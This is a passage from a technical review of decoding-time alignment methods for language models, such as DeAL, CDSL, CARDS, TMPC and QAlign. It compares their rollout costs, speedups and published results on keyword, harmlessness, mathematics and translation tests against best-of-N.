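| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Both | 73% | 72% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | Prompt only | 3% | 86% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | DeAL only | 53% | 79% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | Both | 53% | 86% |

When the prompt didn't mention the length limit, the shortlist often held no token that led to a good short summary. DeAL could still pick a token whose lookahead met the limit, but Falcon's summaries were then often false. Mentioning the limit in the prompt changed the reference model's probabilities, which put better tokens on the shortlist without adding rollouts. Summaries made with both this prompt and DeAL did not differ significantly in faithfulness from those made with the prompt alone.

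Putting the requirement in the prompt works only if the user can state it in words and is willing to show it to the model. A reward model trained on thousands of human comparisons may reflect preferences that nobody has written down. Even with the length limit in the prompt and the software checking the length of five lookaheads at every token, about a quarter of Falcon's summaries and almost half of MPT's were too long.

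### Cutting the rollouts short

If every rollout stops after L tokens, each token of the answer takes at most k·m·L rollout tokens, and the total grows in proportion to T instead of T². With ten candidates and L = 32, a 1,024-token answer takes about 322,000 rollout tokens instead of 5.24 million. At 49 milliseconds per pass, the speed estimated above for Transfer Q\* on one graphics card, the generation time falls from about seven hours to 27 minutes.

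The price is that the reward model reads fragments again, except near the end of the answer.

Two studies that varied the lookahead length reached opposite conclusions. Lu and colleagues' keyword method, as noted earlier, worked best with five to seven tokens. *DeepLook* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a model try several continuations of a mathematics solution and ranked them by the model's confidence in the text that followed. Extending the lookahead from one segment of text to 16 raised DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 73.3% to 83.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30.

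The studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A keyword that suits the sentence should appear within a few words, while a bad step in a proof can take much longer to cause a visible problem. Neither study used a learned reward model, so neither shows how long a rollout must be for such a model to score it reliably.

### Letting a small model write the rollouts

DeAL's design allows one model to propose candidates and a second, less compute-intensive model to write the lookaheads. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but Nakshatri and colleagues tested two versions of it.

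In the simpler one, the large model supplies the candidates and a small draft model generates all the lookaheads. If a draft token takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model token, the time per token kept falls from about 1 + kL to 1 + ckL, measured in large-model token times. The speedup therefore cannot exceed 1/c, however long the lookahead.

In practice, c is much larger than the ratio of the models' sizes. OPT-125M has about a hundredth of the parameters of OPT-13B but took 7.7% as long per token, which limits the speedup to 13 times. Qwen1.5-0.5B took 34% to 38% as long as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, which limits the speedup to just under three times.

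The second version, constrained decoding with speculative lookaheads (CDSL), avoids most of the candidate searches. It builds on speculative decoding, which speeds up ordinary generation by having a large model check several tokens in one pass.

1. The draft model writes the next three or five tokens, depending on the task, always taking the most probable one.
2. The large model reads these tokens in a single pass, which reveals the token it would have chosen at each position. The software accepts the draft up to the first disagreement.
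3. The reward function scores the text up to that point.
4. If the large model agreed with enough of the draft and the reward is high enough, the software keeps all the accepted tokens and returns to step 1.
5. If the models agreed but the reward is too low, the software searches for the next token, using three candidates from the large model and lookaheads from the draft model.
6. If the models disagreed too much, the large model may first write a token itself. The software keeps it if a draft lookahead from there earns a high enough reward, and otherwise runs the same search as in step 5.

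In an easy passage, the large model therefore runs once for several tokens, without any comparison of candidates. On the harmless-reply task, OPT-13B ran 0.56 times per token kept when paired with OPT-125M, compared with 14.72 times when it generated every lookahead itself.

The keyword test used 1,000 examples from CommonGen. The harmlessness test used 2,000 HH-RLHF conversations in which a user tries to get a harmful answer. A reward model guided the replies in that test, and a separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified them as harmless or harmful. The table gives the percentage of sentences that contain every keyword and the percentage of replies classified as harmless. The results for each large model use its smallest draft model, and speedups are relative to generating lookaheads with the large model.

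| Task and models | Greedy decoding | Large-model lookahead | Draft-only lookahead | CDSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, OPT-13B with 125M | 60.8% | 93.1% | 81.7% (5.4×) | 79.8% (5.5×) |
| Keywords, Bloomz-7.1B with 560M | 88.3% | 96.4% | 92.3% (2.5×) | 92.5% (3.5×) |
| Keywords, Qwen1.5-7B with 0.5B | 85.7% | 96.2% | 94.3% (2.5×) | 93.0% (3.0×) |
| Harmless, OPT-13B with 125M | 80.3% | 91.8% | 89.7% (7.2×) | 87.9% (12.2×) |
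| Harmless, Bloomz-7.1B with 560M | 72.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% (2.8×) | 82.2% (3.2×) |
| Harmless, Qwen1.5-7B with 0.5B | 91.8% | 97.2% | 97.3% (2.4×) | 95.6% (5.4×) |

CDSL's speedups range from 2.96 to 12.15 times, and the highest depends on OPT-125M needing unusually little compute compared with the large model it is paired with. Nakshatri and colleagues advertise a range that starts at 2.2, but that figure matches the slowest draft-only result.

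Across all the model pairs, CDSL kept between 47% and 76% of the large-model lookaheads' improvement over greedy decoding. For OPT-13B with the 125M draft, 12% of replies were harmful with CDSL, compared with 8% with large-model lookaheads and 20% with greedy decoding. The draft-only version usually kept more of the improvement but was slower. This is expected, because CDSL accepts any draft that passes its thresholds, while the draft-only version always looks for the best of three candidates. On the keyword task, a stricter reward threshold satisfied more constraints but made CDSL slower.

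The draft model can be surprisingly weak. On the validation examples, OPT-125M by itself used all the keywords in only 1.5% of its sentences, yet its lookaheads raised OPT-13B's test result from 61% to 82%. Its task was easy, since it only had to look three tokens ahead for a keyword.

A full rollout would be much harder for the draft model because it would have to finish the answer, and each score would measure how well the *small* model can continue from that token. In the example about 91, a draft model that can't factorise would give "No" a low score. The results for three- and five-token lookaheads therefore don't show that small models can write full rollouts.

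CDSL also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, and the developer has to tune the thresholds for each pair of models and each task. The speedups, like the cost figures from the same study, leave out the reward model's running time. The harmlessness figures don't measure whether the replies are useful. In one conversation, CDSL with Bloomz replied "No, I'm not" to a user who had asked where to dump toxic waste and then listed old electronics, drugs and dead bodies.

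### Choosing segments instead of tokens

Another way to reduce computation is to make fewer choices. For example, the software can sample ten versions of the next 32 tokens, complete each one to the end of the answer, and keep the best 32-token segment. A 1,024-token answer then requires 32 choices and about 169,000 generated tokens, roughly half as many as 32-token lookaheads at every position. With this method, the reward model scores only finished answers.

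The drawback is that ten samples cover only a tiny fraction of the plausible 32-token passages, whereas the ten most probable tokens often account for most of the probability at a position. If none of the sampled passages is good, the method can't repair a single bad word in the middle of one.

#### CARDS

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, or CARDS, drops the rollouts altogether. It generates text in segments that end where the language model becomes uncertain about the next token, or at a length limit such as 32 tokens.

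CARDS samples one segment at a time and either keeps it or tries again. If r is the reward of the text including the new segment and t is the number of tokens so far, the probability of keeping it is

$$P(\text{keep}) = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,(r - \tau(t))/\beta}\right), \qquad \tau(t) = r_0 + \frac{t}{n}\,(r^\star - r_0)$$

The threshold τ starts at r₀, slightly above the reward of the prompt alone, and rises towards the target r\* as the text approaches its maximum length n. Longer prefixes tend to score higher, so a fixed threshold would be too strict early on or too lenient later. With β = 0.5, a segment that scores one point below the threshold has a 14% chance of acceptance. CARDS always accepts a segment that scores above the threshold, without generating more to find a better one.

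The table shows the average number of passes per answer on HH-RLHF and the time for 100 answers, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Language model passes | Reward model passes | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

With a Mistral model of the same size, CARDS took 48.4 minutes and best-of-20 took 236.7. The saving doesn't seem to have lowered quality in these tests. GPT-4 scored the Llama answers an average of 6.28 with CARDS, 5.80 with best-of-20 and 5.82 with ARGS.

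The comparison with ARGS depends heavily on the set-up. CARDS was about three times as fast here, but in the timings by Xu and colleagues it took 11 times as long as ARGS. The ARGS run in the table scored 40 candidates per token instead of the usual ten. ARGS can also score its candidates in a batch, whereas CARDS has to accept one segment before starting the next, and its segments have unpredictable lengths. Its developers acknowledge that running it in batches is still a problem.

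It is also unclear whether CARDS works for long answers. *TreeBoN* (2024), which combines best-of-N with a tree search, tested answers longer than 128 tokens. The reward model's score for the first third of an answer had little correlation with its score for the whole answer, even when the fragment ended at a complete segment. A few segments make up much of a 128-token answer but only a small part of a long one, and CARDS does not use rollouts to generate the rest before scoring.

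#### Textual Model Predictive Control

In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) still generate complete answers but discard less of the text. In model predictive control, a method from engineering, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan, and plans again. DeAL does the same with text, one token at a time. Textual Model Predictive Control (TMPC) instead rewrites the whole answer a few times.

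The model first writes a complete answer. In each of three rounds, it writes three more, and the software divides them into segments and scores each one. Segments that score above a threshold go into a small buffer, where better segments gradually replace weaker ones. The prompt for the next round includes the buffer, so the model can build on the best passages. The process takes ten generations, and its cost grows in proportion to T.

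A segment is a sentence in translation and a group of related sentences in a long reply. Programs have no convenient equivalent, so in code, a segment is progress on a unit test, a small program that checks one aspect of the code.

On long HH-RLHF replies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average reward rose from 4.36 after one round to 4.53 after two and 4.60 after three. GPT-4 preferred the results to best-of-20 more often than not, although best-of-20 generates twice as many answers. Generating a reply took 108 seconds, compared with 363 for ARGS and 8 for the model on its own. Running each round's three rewrites in parallel would reduce the 108 seconds.

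The translation results look stronger than they are. The table gives scores for translating Chinese fiction, where higher is better.

| Target language | Unguided model | Best-of-60 | TMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 91.0 | 94.6 |
| Russian | 86.3 | 84.9 | 91.5 |
| German | 89.0 | 82.7 | 91.7 |

Best-of-60 did worse than the unguided model in Russian and German. Choosing among 60 complete translations should help if the reward model and the evaluation agree, so in those languages TMPC was compared with a method whose reward scores were misleading. A simpler method that wrote a full translation and then rewrote each sentence separately scored 92.7, 90.4 and 91.0 for English, Russian and German. It therefore achieved most of TMPC's improvement in English without TMPC's search for segments.

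TMPC passed all the tests on 61% of 500 short Python problems. It also used the test results as its reward, so this figure shows how well it can use feedback from tests, which a user may not have.

TMPC depends on the model to use the buffered passages well. A model that follows instructions poorly could ignore them or copy them clumsily. The token-by-token procedure doesn't have this problem because it forces its chosen token into the text.

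The next table compares how much text each method generates, assuming ten candidates for methods that compare candidates. The CARDS figure comes from the Llama test, and the others are calculated from the settings.

| Method | What the reward model reads | 128-token answer | 1,024-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollouts at every token | Finished answers | 81,280 | 5.24 million |
| 32-token lookahead at every token | Mostly fragments | 35,680 | 322,400 |
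| Full rollouts every 32 tokens | Finished answers | 3,200 | 168,960 |
| Ten complete answers, as in TMPC | Segments of finished answers | 1,280 | 10,240 |
| CARDS | Fragments that end at a segment | 833 | no measurement |

### Rollouts only where the model is uncertain

Many tokens don't need rollouts. After "New York", for example, "City" may be almost certain, and ten rollouts would only confirm it. Several methods therefore branch only where the model's next-token probabilities are spread over many options.

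*DeepLook* compares continuations only when the model's confidence drops, and at most twice per problem. It divides a solution into segments and measures the model's average confidence in each one. When confidence falls below a threshold based on the last eight segments, it deletes the current segment and samples 64 replacements. It extends each replacement by several more segments and ranks the replacements by the model's average confidence in those added segments. The best one becomes the main solution. *DeepLook* also completes some of the others and chooses the answer by a vote among all the finished solutions.

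Yang and colleagues tested *DeepLook* with four open models on four mathematics competitions of 30 problems each. It used 87.3% fewer tokens than DeepConf-low, which generates many solutions and filters them by confidence. *DeepLook* was at least as accurate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and competition, which is too few to establish a difference in accuracy.

The method still generated about 467,000 tokens per problem with Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, roughly 30 times the length of one solution, and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.3%. Generating full rollouts for ten candidates at every token of such a solution would take about 1.25 billion tokens.

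The trigger may be less selective than its name suggests. The threshold is the 10th percentile of eight values, including the current segment's. By the usual definition of a percentile, a segment falls below it only if it has the lowest confidence of the eight. If confidence fluctuated at random, one segment in eight would qualify, and much of the saving in compute would come from the limit of two rounds. Wrong solutions do contain more low-confidence segments than correct ones (about 11.6 versus 5.7 on average for Qwen3-32B). But the method also needs a good way to choose a branch. When the software picked a random replacement after each trigger, accuracy rose by 4.9 points for Qwen3-32B and by only 0.1 for DeepSeek-R1-8B.

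Confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether a statement is true. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, *DeepLook* scored 64.6% with DeepSeek-R1-8B, while DeepConf-low scored 71.7%. A made-up fact can lead to a fluent, confident continuation, which ranks highly. A good reward model could improve the ranking, but it wouldn't help when the model confidently makes a false statement, because the software would never start a rollout at that point.

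A model can also be uncertain about a choice that doesn't affect the answer, such as "the" or "it". *Entropy-Tree* (2026) therefore adds a second filter, which uses the model's attention to estimate how much a token matters before branching on it. *EAGer* (2025) branches on uncertainty alone. It found more correct answers than generating every solution separately and used up to 40% fewer tokens, or up to 65% fewer when it could check against the known answer.

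### Rollouts without a reward model

One can also remove the reward model and score rollouts by their probability. Ji and colleagues do this to sample from the power distribution, the result of raising every answer's probability to a power such as 4.

The paper's example shows why raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power requires rollouts. Asked for 2 + 2, a hypothetical model starts with a plan 40% of the time and with a guess 60% of the time. A plan leads to the right answer in 95% of cases, a guess in 55%. Raising only the first step's probabilities to the fourth power makes a guess even more likely, at 84%. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the same power makes a plan more likely, at 55%, because most of its probability is on one answer, while a guess's is split between two. Rollouts can reveal this difference before the first step is chosen.

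Scoring rollouts by probability doesn't require a second network, as a learned reward does, because the language model already computes each token's probability as it generates text. The probability of a truncated rollout is also exact for the text generated so far, though truncating loses information about the rest of the answer.

The experiments used eight candidates, eight rollouts per candidate, and blocks of 192 tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 0.22 minutes per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The answers averaged 667 tokens, so each token took about 20 milliseconds, which is too short for 64 rollouts at every position. Much of the saving almost certainly comes from working in blocks.

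The rollout method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 75.8%. Sharpening each token separately reached 69.0%, so looking ahead added almost seven points. A majority vote among 16 ordinary answers did better, at 78.9%, but the rollout method beat the vote with the same model on the other two test sets, which covered programming and science. Changing the number of candidates and rollouts within a moderate range made little difference. Omitting the jackknife correction described earlier lowered accuracy by an average of 4.29%.

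*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced power sampling for reasoning, using a much slower method. The method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and accepts or rejects each change according to its probability. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, it took 2.5 minutes per problem and solved 74.8% of them.

*Power-SMC* (2026) speeds up the same task by up to 17.6 times without separate rollouts for each candidate. It generates several answers in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the power distribution, and periodically drops low-weight answers in favour of high-weight ones. Every token it generates extends a possible final answer, so it discards much less text than the rollout procedure.

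The weakness of *Power-SMC* is that it draws tokens from sharpened next-token probabilities, which don't account for how good the ending will be. In the example, it would start with a guess 84% of the time. With eight answers in the pool, there is a 24% chance that none begins with a plan, and later reweighting can't bring back a missing option.

Power sampling by any of these methods favours continuations to which the model assigns high probability. That can help with mathematics, where correct solutions often share a conclusion, but it can't make a model more polite or careful than it already tends to be. Rollouts still need an external score for qualities like these.

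*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) removes the search at generation time by training the model to imitate its own power distribution. With a single answer, the trained model scored higher than published power sampling with 64 candidates, by 2.4 points on MATH500 and 3.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

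## What experiments show about the quality of the answers

Rollouts improved on the unguided model in the papers that introduced DeAL and Transfer Q\*. It is much less clear whether they beat other methods given the same amount of computation. In most tests, the rollout method generated far more text than its competitors, and at least one test stopped the rollouts before they were complete.

### Sentences with required keywords

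DeAL's keyword test is the easiest to interpret because a program can check the result. Huang and colleagues gave three models the required keywords in the prompt, then compared ordinary generation with DeAL.

| Model | All keywords present, prompt only | All keywords present, with DeAL | Average share of keywords, prompt only | Average share of keywords, with DeAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 62% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
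| MPT-7B-Instruct | 71% | 85% | 91% | 96% |
| Dolly-v2-3B | 30% | 51% | 65% | 79% |

The check that guided the search also produced the "all keywords" columns. Because the check is exact, this is not the serious weakness it would be with a learned reward model, but the test still measures only whether the search finds the keywords. Huang and colleagues reported no quality scores because they saw no grammatical faults in the sentences.

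The test did not compare DeAL with repeated sampling, in which the model writes whole sentences until one contains all the keywords. For a 20-token sentence, full rollouts for ten candidates take 1,900 tokens, enough to write 95 complete sentences. If only 5% of a model's random attempts contained all the keywords in a given set, there would still be a 99% chance that at least one of 95 attempts did. Some keyword sets are surely harder, but repeated sampling with the same check would quite possibly have matched DeAL's 80% for Falcon.

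### Helpful and harmless replies

Huang and colleagues asked human annotators to judge whether replies from MPT-7B-Instruct were harmless or helpful, since no program can check these qualities. The prompts came from HarmfulQ, which contains only malicious requests, and from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF. The table gives the percentage of replies that the annotators accepted.

| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
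|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| Beam search, reranked for harmlessness | 40% | 47% | 53% |
| Beam search, reranked for helpfulness | 37% | 40% | 57% |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, joint reward | 100% | 67% | 67% |

The paper doesn't give the number of prompts. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of replies out of 30, so each set probably had 30 prompts. If so, DeAL gave 30 harmless replies on HarmfulQ and the unguided model gave 13, a difference far too large to be chance. However, a perfect score on 30 prompts is compatible with a true rate as low as 88%. The joint reward's lead over safety instructions on helpfulness, 67% against 60%, would be a difference of two replies.

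A model can score 100% on HarmfulQ by refusing everything. DeAL with the harmlessness reward seems to have moved in that direction, since its helpfulness fell below the unguided model's. The joint reward avoided this drop and outperformed a weighted sum of the two separate rewards, which scored 77% on HarmfulQ and 48% on helpfulness with equal weights. The choice of reward mattered a great deal even though the search procedure was unchanged.

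Some harmless replies were also false. When asked whether some people enjoy a particular sexual practice, the unguided model correctly answered yes, but DeAL with the joint reward replied "I don't think so."

DeAL's reward models were less than a fiftieth of the size of the model they steered. It is encouraging that such small scorers were enough, but distinguishing a refusal from harmful instructions is about the easiest task for a reward model. Refusals such as "It is illegal to buy stolen goods" also fit easily within the 32-token lookahead that DeAL used on its other tasks. If the same limit applied here, the reward model scored complete refusals but only the beginnings of long, helpful answers.

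The beam-search rows come closest to best-of-N, since the reward model picks one of several finished answers. Huang and colleagues explain the poor results by saying that good candidates are hard to find so late. That may be right, but beam search tends to return near-copies of one answer, and they don't report how many answers the search kept. Choosing from a few hundred varied samples could have given much better results.

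Another experiment separates the effect of search from that of the reward more cleanly by using the same joint reward model with Dolly-v2-3B, both for reinforcement learning and for DeAL.

| Dolly-v2-3B | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80% | 70% |
| DeAL | 83% | 53% |
| Both | 93% | 70% |

DeAL's search did as well as training on malicious requests, but recovered less than half of training's improvement on ordinary ones. The second result is only suggestive because the samples were small. A developer would also have to run the search for every answer, but would train the model only once.

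### Steering a model that already has preference training

Transfer Q\* starts from a model that already has preference training, so its results are harder to attribute to the rollouts. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 rate pairs of answers from 1 to 10 for relevance, accuracy and insight, on 300 randomly chosen prompts. The table shows how often Transfer Q\* won or tied. The baseline models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

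| Transfer Q\* against | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B | HH-RLHF, Pythia-6.9B | Nectar, Starling-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the original model | 86.67% | 72.00% | 75.34% |
| ARGS on the DPO model | 68.00% | 71.33% | 74.00% |
| DPO model alone | 70.67% | 77.34% | 70.00% |
| Approximate Controlled Decoding | 66.67% | 65.34% | 67.34% |

Ties count in favour of Transfer Q\*, so it would score above 50% even against an equally good method. It lost about a third of its comparisons with the approximate version of Controlled Decoding, so it won more often than it lost only if less than about a third were ties. That is probably the case, but the paper doesn't report ties separately.

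All twelve percentages correspond to an even number of prompts out of 300, which would be a strange coincidence unless GPT-4 judged only 150. If it did, the margin of error on the lower figures is about 7.5 percentage points instead of 5.

The most impressive figure, 86.67%, is also the least informative, because it comes from comparing a steered model that has had preference training with one that hasn't. When ARGS steers the DPO model instead, the figure drops to 68%. In the other two set-ups, the same change makes hardly any difference.

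The comparison with the DPO model alone is more useful, because the same trained model writes both answers, with and without the rollouts. Transfer Q\* won or tied 70% to 77% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that the search improves a model that has already had preference training, at least by GPT-4's judgement. The comparison doesn't measure efficiency, because the DPO model wrote one greedy answer while Transfer Q\* tried ten candidates for every token. No experiment tested best-of-N with the DPO model using the same number of tokens.

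The last row shows results for a version of Controlled Decoding that Chakraborty and colleagues built because the developers' code was unavailable. Their version omits the published method's trained component, which predicts token values.

They also report average rewards, but on a scale that hides the size of the gain:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - r_{\text{SFT}}}{r_{\text{TQ}^*} - r_{\text{SFT}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{SFT}}$ is the original model's average reward and $r_{\text{TQ}^*}$ is that of Transfer Q\*. The original model always scores 0 and Transfer Q\* always scores 1. The DPO model would score 0.5 if the original model, the DPO model and Transfer Q\* had average rewards of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and also if they had 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02.

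The paper's opening chart labels best-of-N the "Oracle", the ideal against which it compares the decoding methods. Transfer Q\* narrows the gap, but best-of-N still does better on the chart's measure. Best-of-N is an ordinary method that anyone with a language model and a reward model can run, yet the GPT-4 comparison doesn't include it.

The sample answers give some idea of what higher rewards mean for answer quality. One prompt asks for the next number after 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. The answer is 126, since each number is twice the previous one plus two. Transfer Q\* produced a tidy explanation that each term is three times the one before, which fails at the third term. The ARGS and approximate Controlled Decoding answers were also wrong. A reward model trained on general preferences may not penalize arithmetic errors, even when it scores a complete rollout.

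### Results with 20-token rollouts

Xu and colleagues compared several methods against the same baseline, a LLaMA-7B model trained with DPO. Each method generated up to 128 tokens in reply to each of 300 HH-RLHF prompts, and GPT-4 compared the answers with the baseline's. The last column counts a tie as half a win.

| Method | Won against DPO | Tied | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.44% | 4.89% | 70.67% | 26.89% |
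| Transfer Q\* | 31.00% | 5.44% | 63.56% | 33.72% |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 37.89% | 8.11% | 54.00% | 41.94% |
| GenARM | 48.00% | 6.89% | 45.11% | 51.44% |

In direct comparisons, GenARM, which uses a trained next-token scorer, scored 69.44% against ARGS and 69.17% against Transfer Q\*.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chakraborty and colleagues, who found that Transfer Q\* won or tied 77% of the time against a DPO model on the same dataset. The equivalent figure in the test by Xu and colleagues is 36%. The two groups used different language models, reward models and instructions for GPT-4, any of which could explain part of the difference.

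Another possible cause is the model that wrote the rollouts. Xu and colleagues say that GenARM and ARGS steered a LLaMA-7B model without preference training, but they don't say whether Transfer Q\* had a preference-trained baseline. Its theory depends on such a baseline, which may have been missing. If Transfer Q\* did have one, the steering apparently made a good model worse.

The rollouts were also only 20 tokens long. If an answer runs to the 128-token limit, more than four-fifths of the choices depend on unfinished text. The test therefore compares scoring a fragment immediately, as ARGS does, with scoring a slightly longer fragment. The longer fragments raised the score against DPO by about seven points but took roughly 17 times as long to run. With only 300 prompts, that improvement could be partly chance.

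Full rollouts might have done much better, or only a little better if the reward model's mistakes on finished answers were the main problem. The experiment can't show which. If Chakraborty and colleagues ran the same implementation of Transfer Q\*, their results also show little about full rollouts.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues did compare GenARM with best-of-N. They used 7-billion-parameter reward models to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. GenARM beat best-of-16 at every model size in direct comparisons. When each method was compared with GPT-4 instead, best-of-16 scored higher than GenARM with a correction for answer length and lower without it.

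On these longer answers, ARGS produced gibberish at its usual reward weight of 1.5, and the researchers had to reduce the weight to 0.4. They didn't include Transfer Q\* in this experiment. Best-of-16 would have been easy to add to the first experiment for comparison, because it generates about a fortieth of the text that full rollouts would need for a 128-token answer.

### What the same tokens would buy elsewhere

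Generating full rollouts for ten candidate tokens at each position of a 128-token answer takes 81,280 tokens, as many as 635 complete answers. If the rewards of those answers were normally distributed, the best of the 635 would score about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16.

Token-by-token search can beat best-of-N in principle, because it can build an answer that the reference model would almost never write in a single attempt. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, the reference model is equally likely to choose the right or the wrong token at each position, and the reward is the number of right tokens. The model writes a perfect answer about once in a million attempts. At each position, the search tries both tokens, averages the scores of each one's rollouts and keeps the token with the higher average. The table compares the two methods for the same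 number of generated tokens.

| Rollouts per candidate | Equivalent number of complete answers | Right tokens, full rollouts | Right tokens, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 190 | 18.6 | 15.9 |

With one rollout per candidate, the number Transfer Q\* uses, the two methods do equally well. At the first position, the other 19 tokens create so much noise that the search picks the right token only 63% of the time. With ten rollouts, the search picks correctly about 85% of the time and does much better than the other method.

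The example favours token search because the reward model makes no mistakes and each correct token raises the reward separately. If the reward were 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else, almost all the rollouts would score 0, and the search would have no basis for choosing between tokens until close to the end.

Published comparisons at equal budgets have tested kinds of guided decoding that don't score candidates by generating full continuations. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* did better than best-of-N in the equal-budget test described earlier, but Quamar and colleagues didn't complete the answer from each block before choosing.

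*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) steers generation with a preference-trained model and the model it came from. On one dataset, best-of-N matched this method with only four samples but used roughly twice as much compute. One reward model, trained on a tenth of the data, picked the best-of-N answers, and another, trained on all of it, judged the results. A method couldn't score higher just by exploiting errors in the model that guided it, unless the judging model made the same errors.

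Best-of-N can also use its samples more efficiently than it does in these tests, because some prompts need few samples and others need many. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) first draws a few answers to every prompt in a batch, estimates how the rewards vary, and then gives the remaining samples to the prompts where they should raise the best score most. In the paper's example, an answer is good 95% of the time for one prompt and 5% of the time for another, and the two prompts share 50 samples. Splitting the samples evenly produces a good answer for an average of 1.72 of the two prompts. Drawing ten for each prompt and then giving the rest to any prompt that still lacks a good answer raises the average to 1.87.

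The method was tested on 12 combinations of language model and reward model, with 50 batches of prompts. It generally beat an even split of samples and stayed competitive with even splits that had 20% more samples. The same reward model selected the answers and scored them, so the gains in reward may not all be gains in quality.

There are also theoretical reasons to take best-of-N seriously. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, a properly tuned version is optimal for win rate, the measure used in most of the experiments above. It is optimal both in the number of samples it needs and in the win rate it can achieve with an imperfect reward model. The tuning matters because best-of-N can still exploit the reward model's errors, and they propose a variant that provably prevents this.

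### When more search makes answers worse

Those errors mean that 635 samples may be worse than 16. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows why. Under strong assumptions, including roughly normal rewards, choosing the best of N answers is similar to sampling from π\* with a β that shrinks as N grows. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the paper's approximation gives a β of about 0.62 at N = 16, 0.34 at N = 635 and 0.28 at N = 4,096. Drawing more samples therefore unintentionally weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

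Their alternative, QAlign, keeps β fixed and uses extra computation to approximate the same π\* more closely. It starts with one complete answer y and repeats three steps.

1. Pick a random position in the answer.
2. Keep the text before that position and have the reference model write a new ending, which gives a new answer y′.
3. Replace y with y′ with the probability below. Otherwise, keep y.

$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,(r(x,y') - r(x,y))/\beta}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

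|y| is the number of tokens in y. The formula doesn't contain the reference model's probabilities, because that model writes the new endings and therefore already proposes probable ones more often. The length ratio corrects for the fact that a longer answer has more positions to choose from. As in Cascade Reward Sampling, a text that scores lower still has some chance of acceptance.

Each QAlign step generates a full rollout from a prefix and scores it with an outcome reward model. The token-by-token procedure does this too, but QAlign can keep the whole rollout and later rewrite any part of it. A step replaces half the answer on average, so 81,280 tokens would be enough for about 1,260 steps on a 128-token answer. The steps must run one after another, whereas best-of-N can generate all its answers in parallel.

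On questions with a definite answer, QAlign returns the most common answer among its samples. For open-ended tasks, it returns the text that shares the most words with the other samples. It doesn't select the highest-scoring answer in either case.

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained specially for mathematics. QAlign kept improving as the budget grew towards 4,096 solutions per problem. Best-of-N also improved at first and overtook QAlign for a while, but then began to make more mistakes.

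The next experiment used the eight-billion-parameter models of the open Tulu 3 family, with a general reward model trained on that family's preference data. Best-of-N began to deteriorate at a smaller budget than before. The table gives accuracy with 1,024 samples per question. In a weighted vote, answers with higher rewards count more.

| Test | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | Majority vote, DPO model |
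|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 31.6% | 49.4% | 53.0% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.3% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.3% | 43.7% | 46.1% | 51.5% | 45.4% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.3% | 72.6% | 49.5% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 53.5% | 62.3% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 65.6% |

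On average, best-of-1,024 scored nine points lower than a majority vote that didn't use the reward model, but it still did better than no search. QAlign's average is 57% higher than that of a single answer, so a single answer averages about 43%.

Part of QAlign's advantage comes from voting. A vote averages out individual mistakes, while best-of-N picks a single answer, often the one the reward model overrates most. The weighted vote is a fairer comparison because it has the same target distribution as QAlign and also uses voting. It averaged eight points less than QAlign, mostly because it did far worse than an ordinary vote on IFEval. QAlign also had a higher average than the DPO model, but the DPO model with a majority vote did slightly better on three of the five tests.

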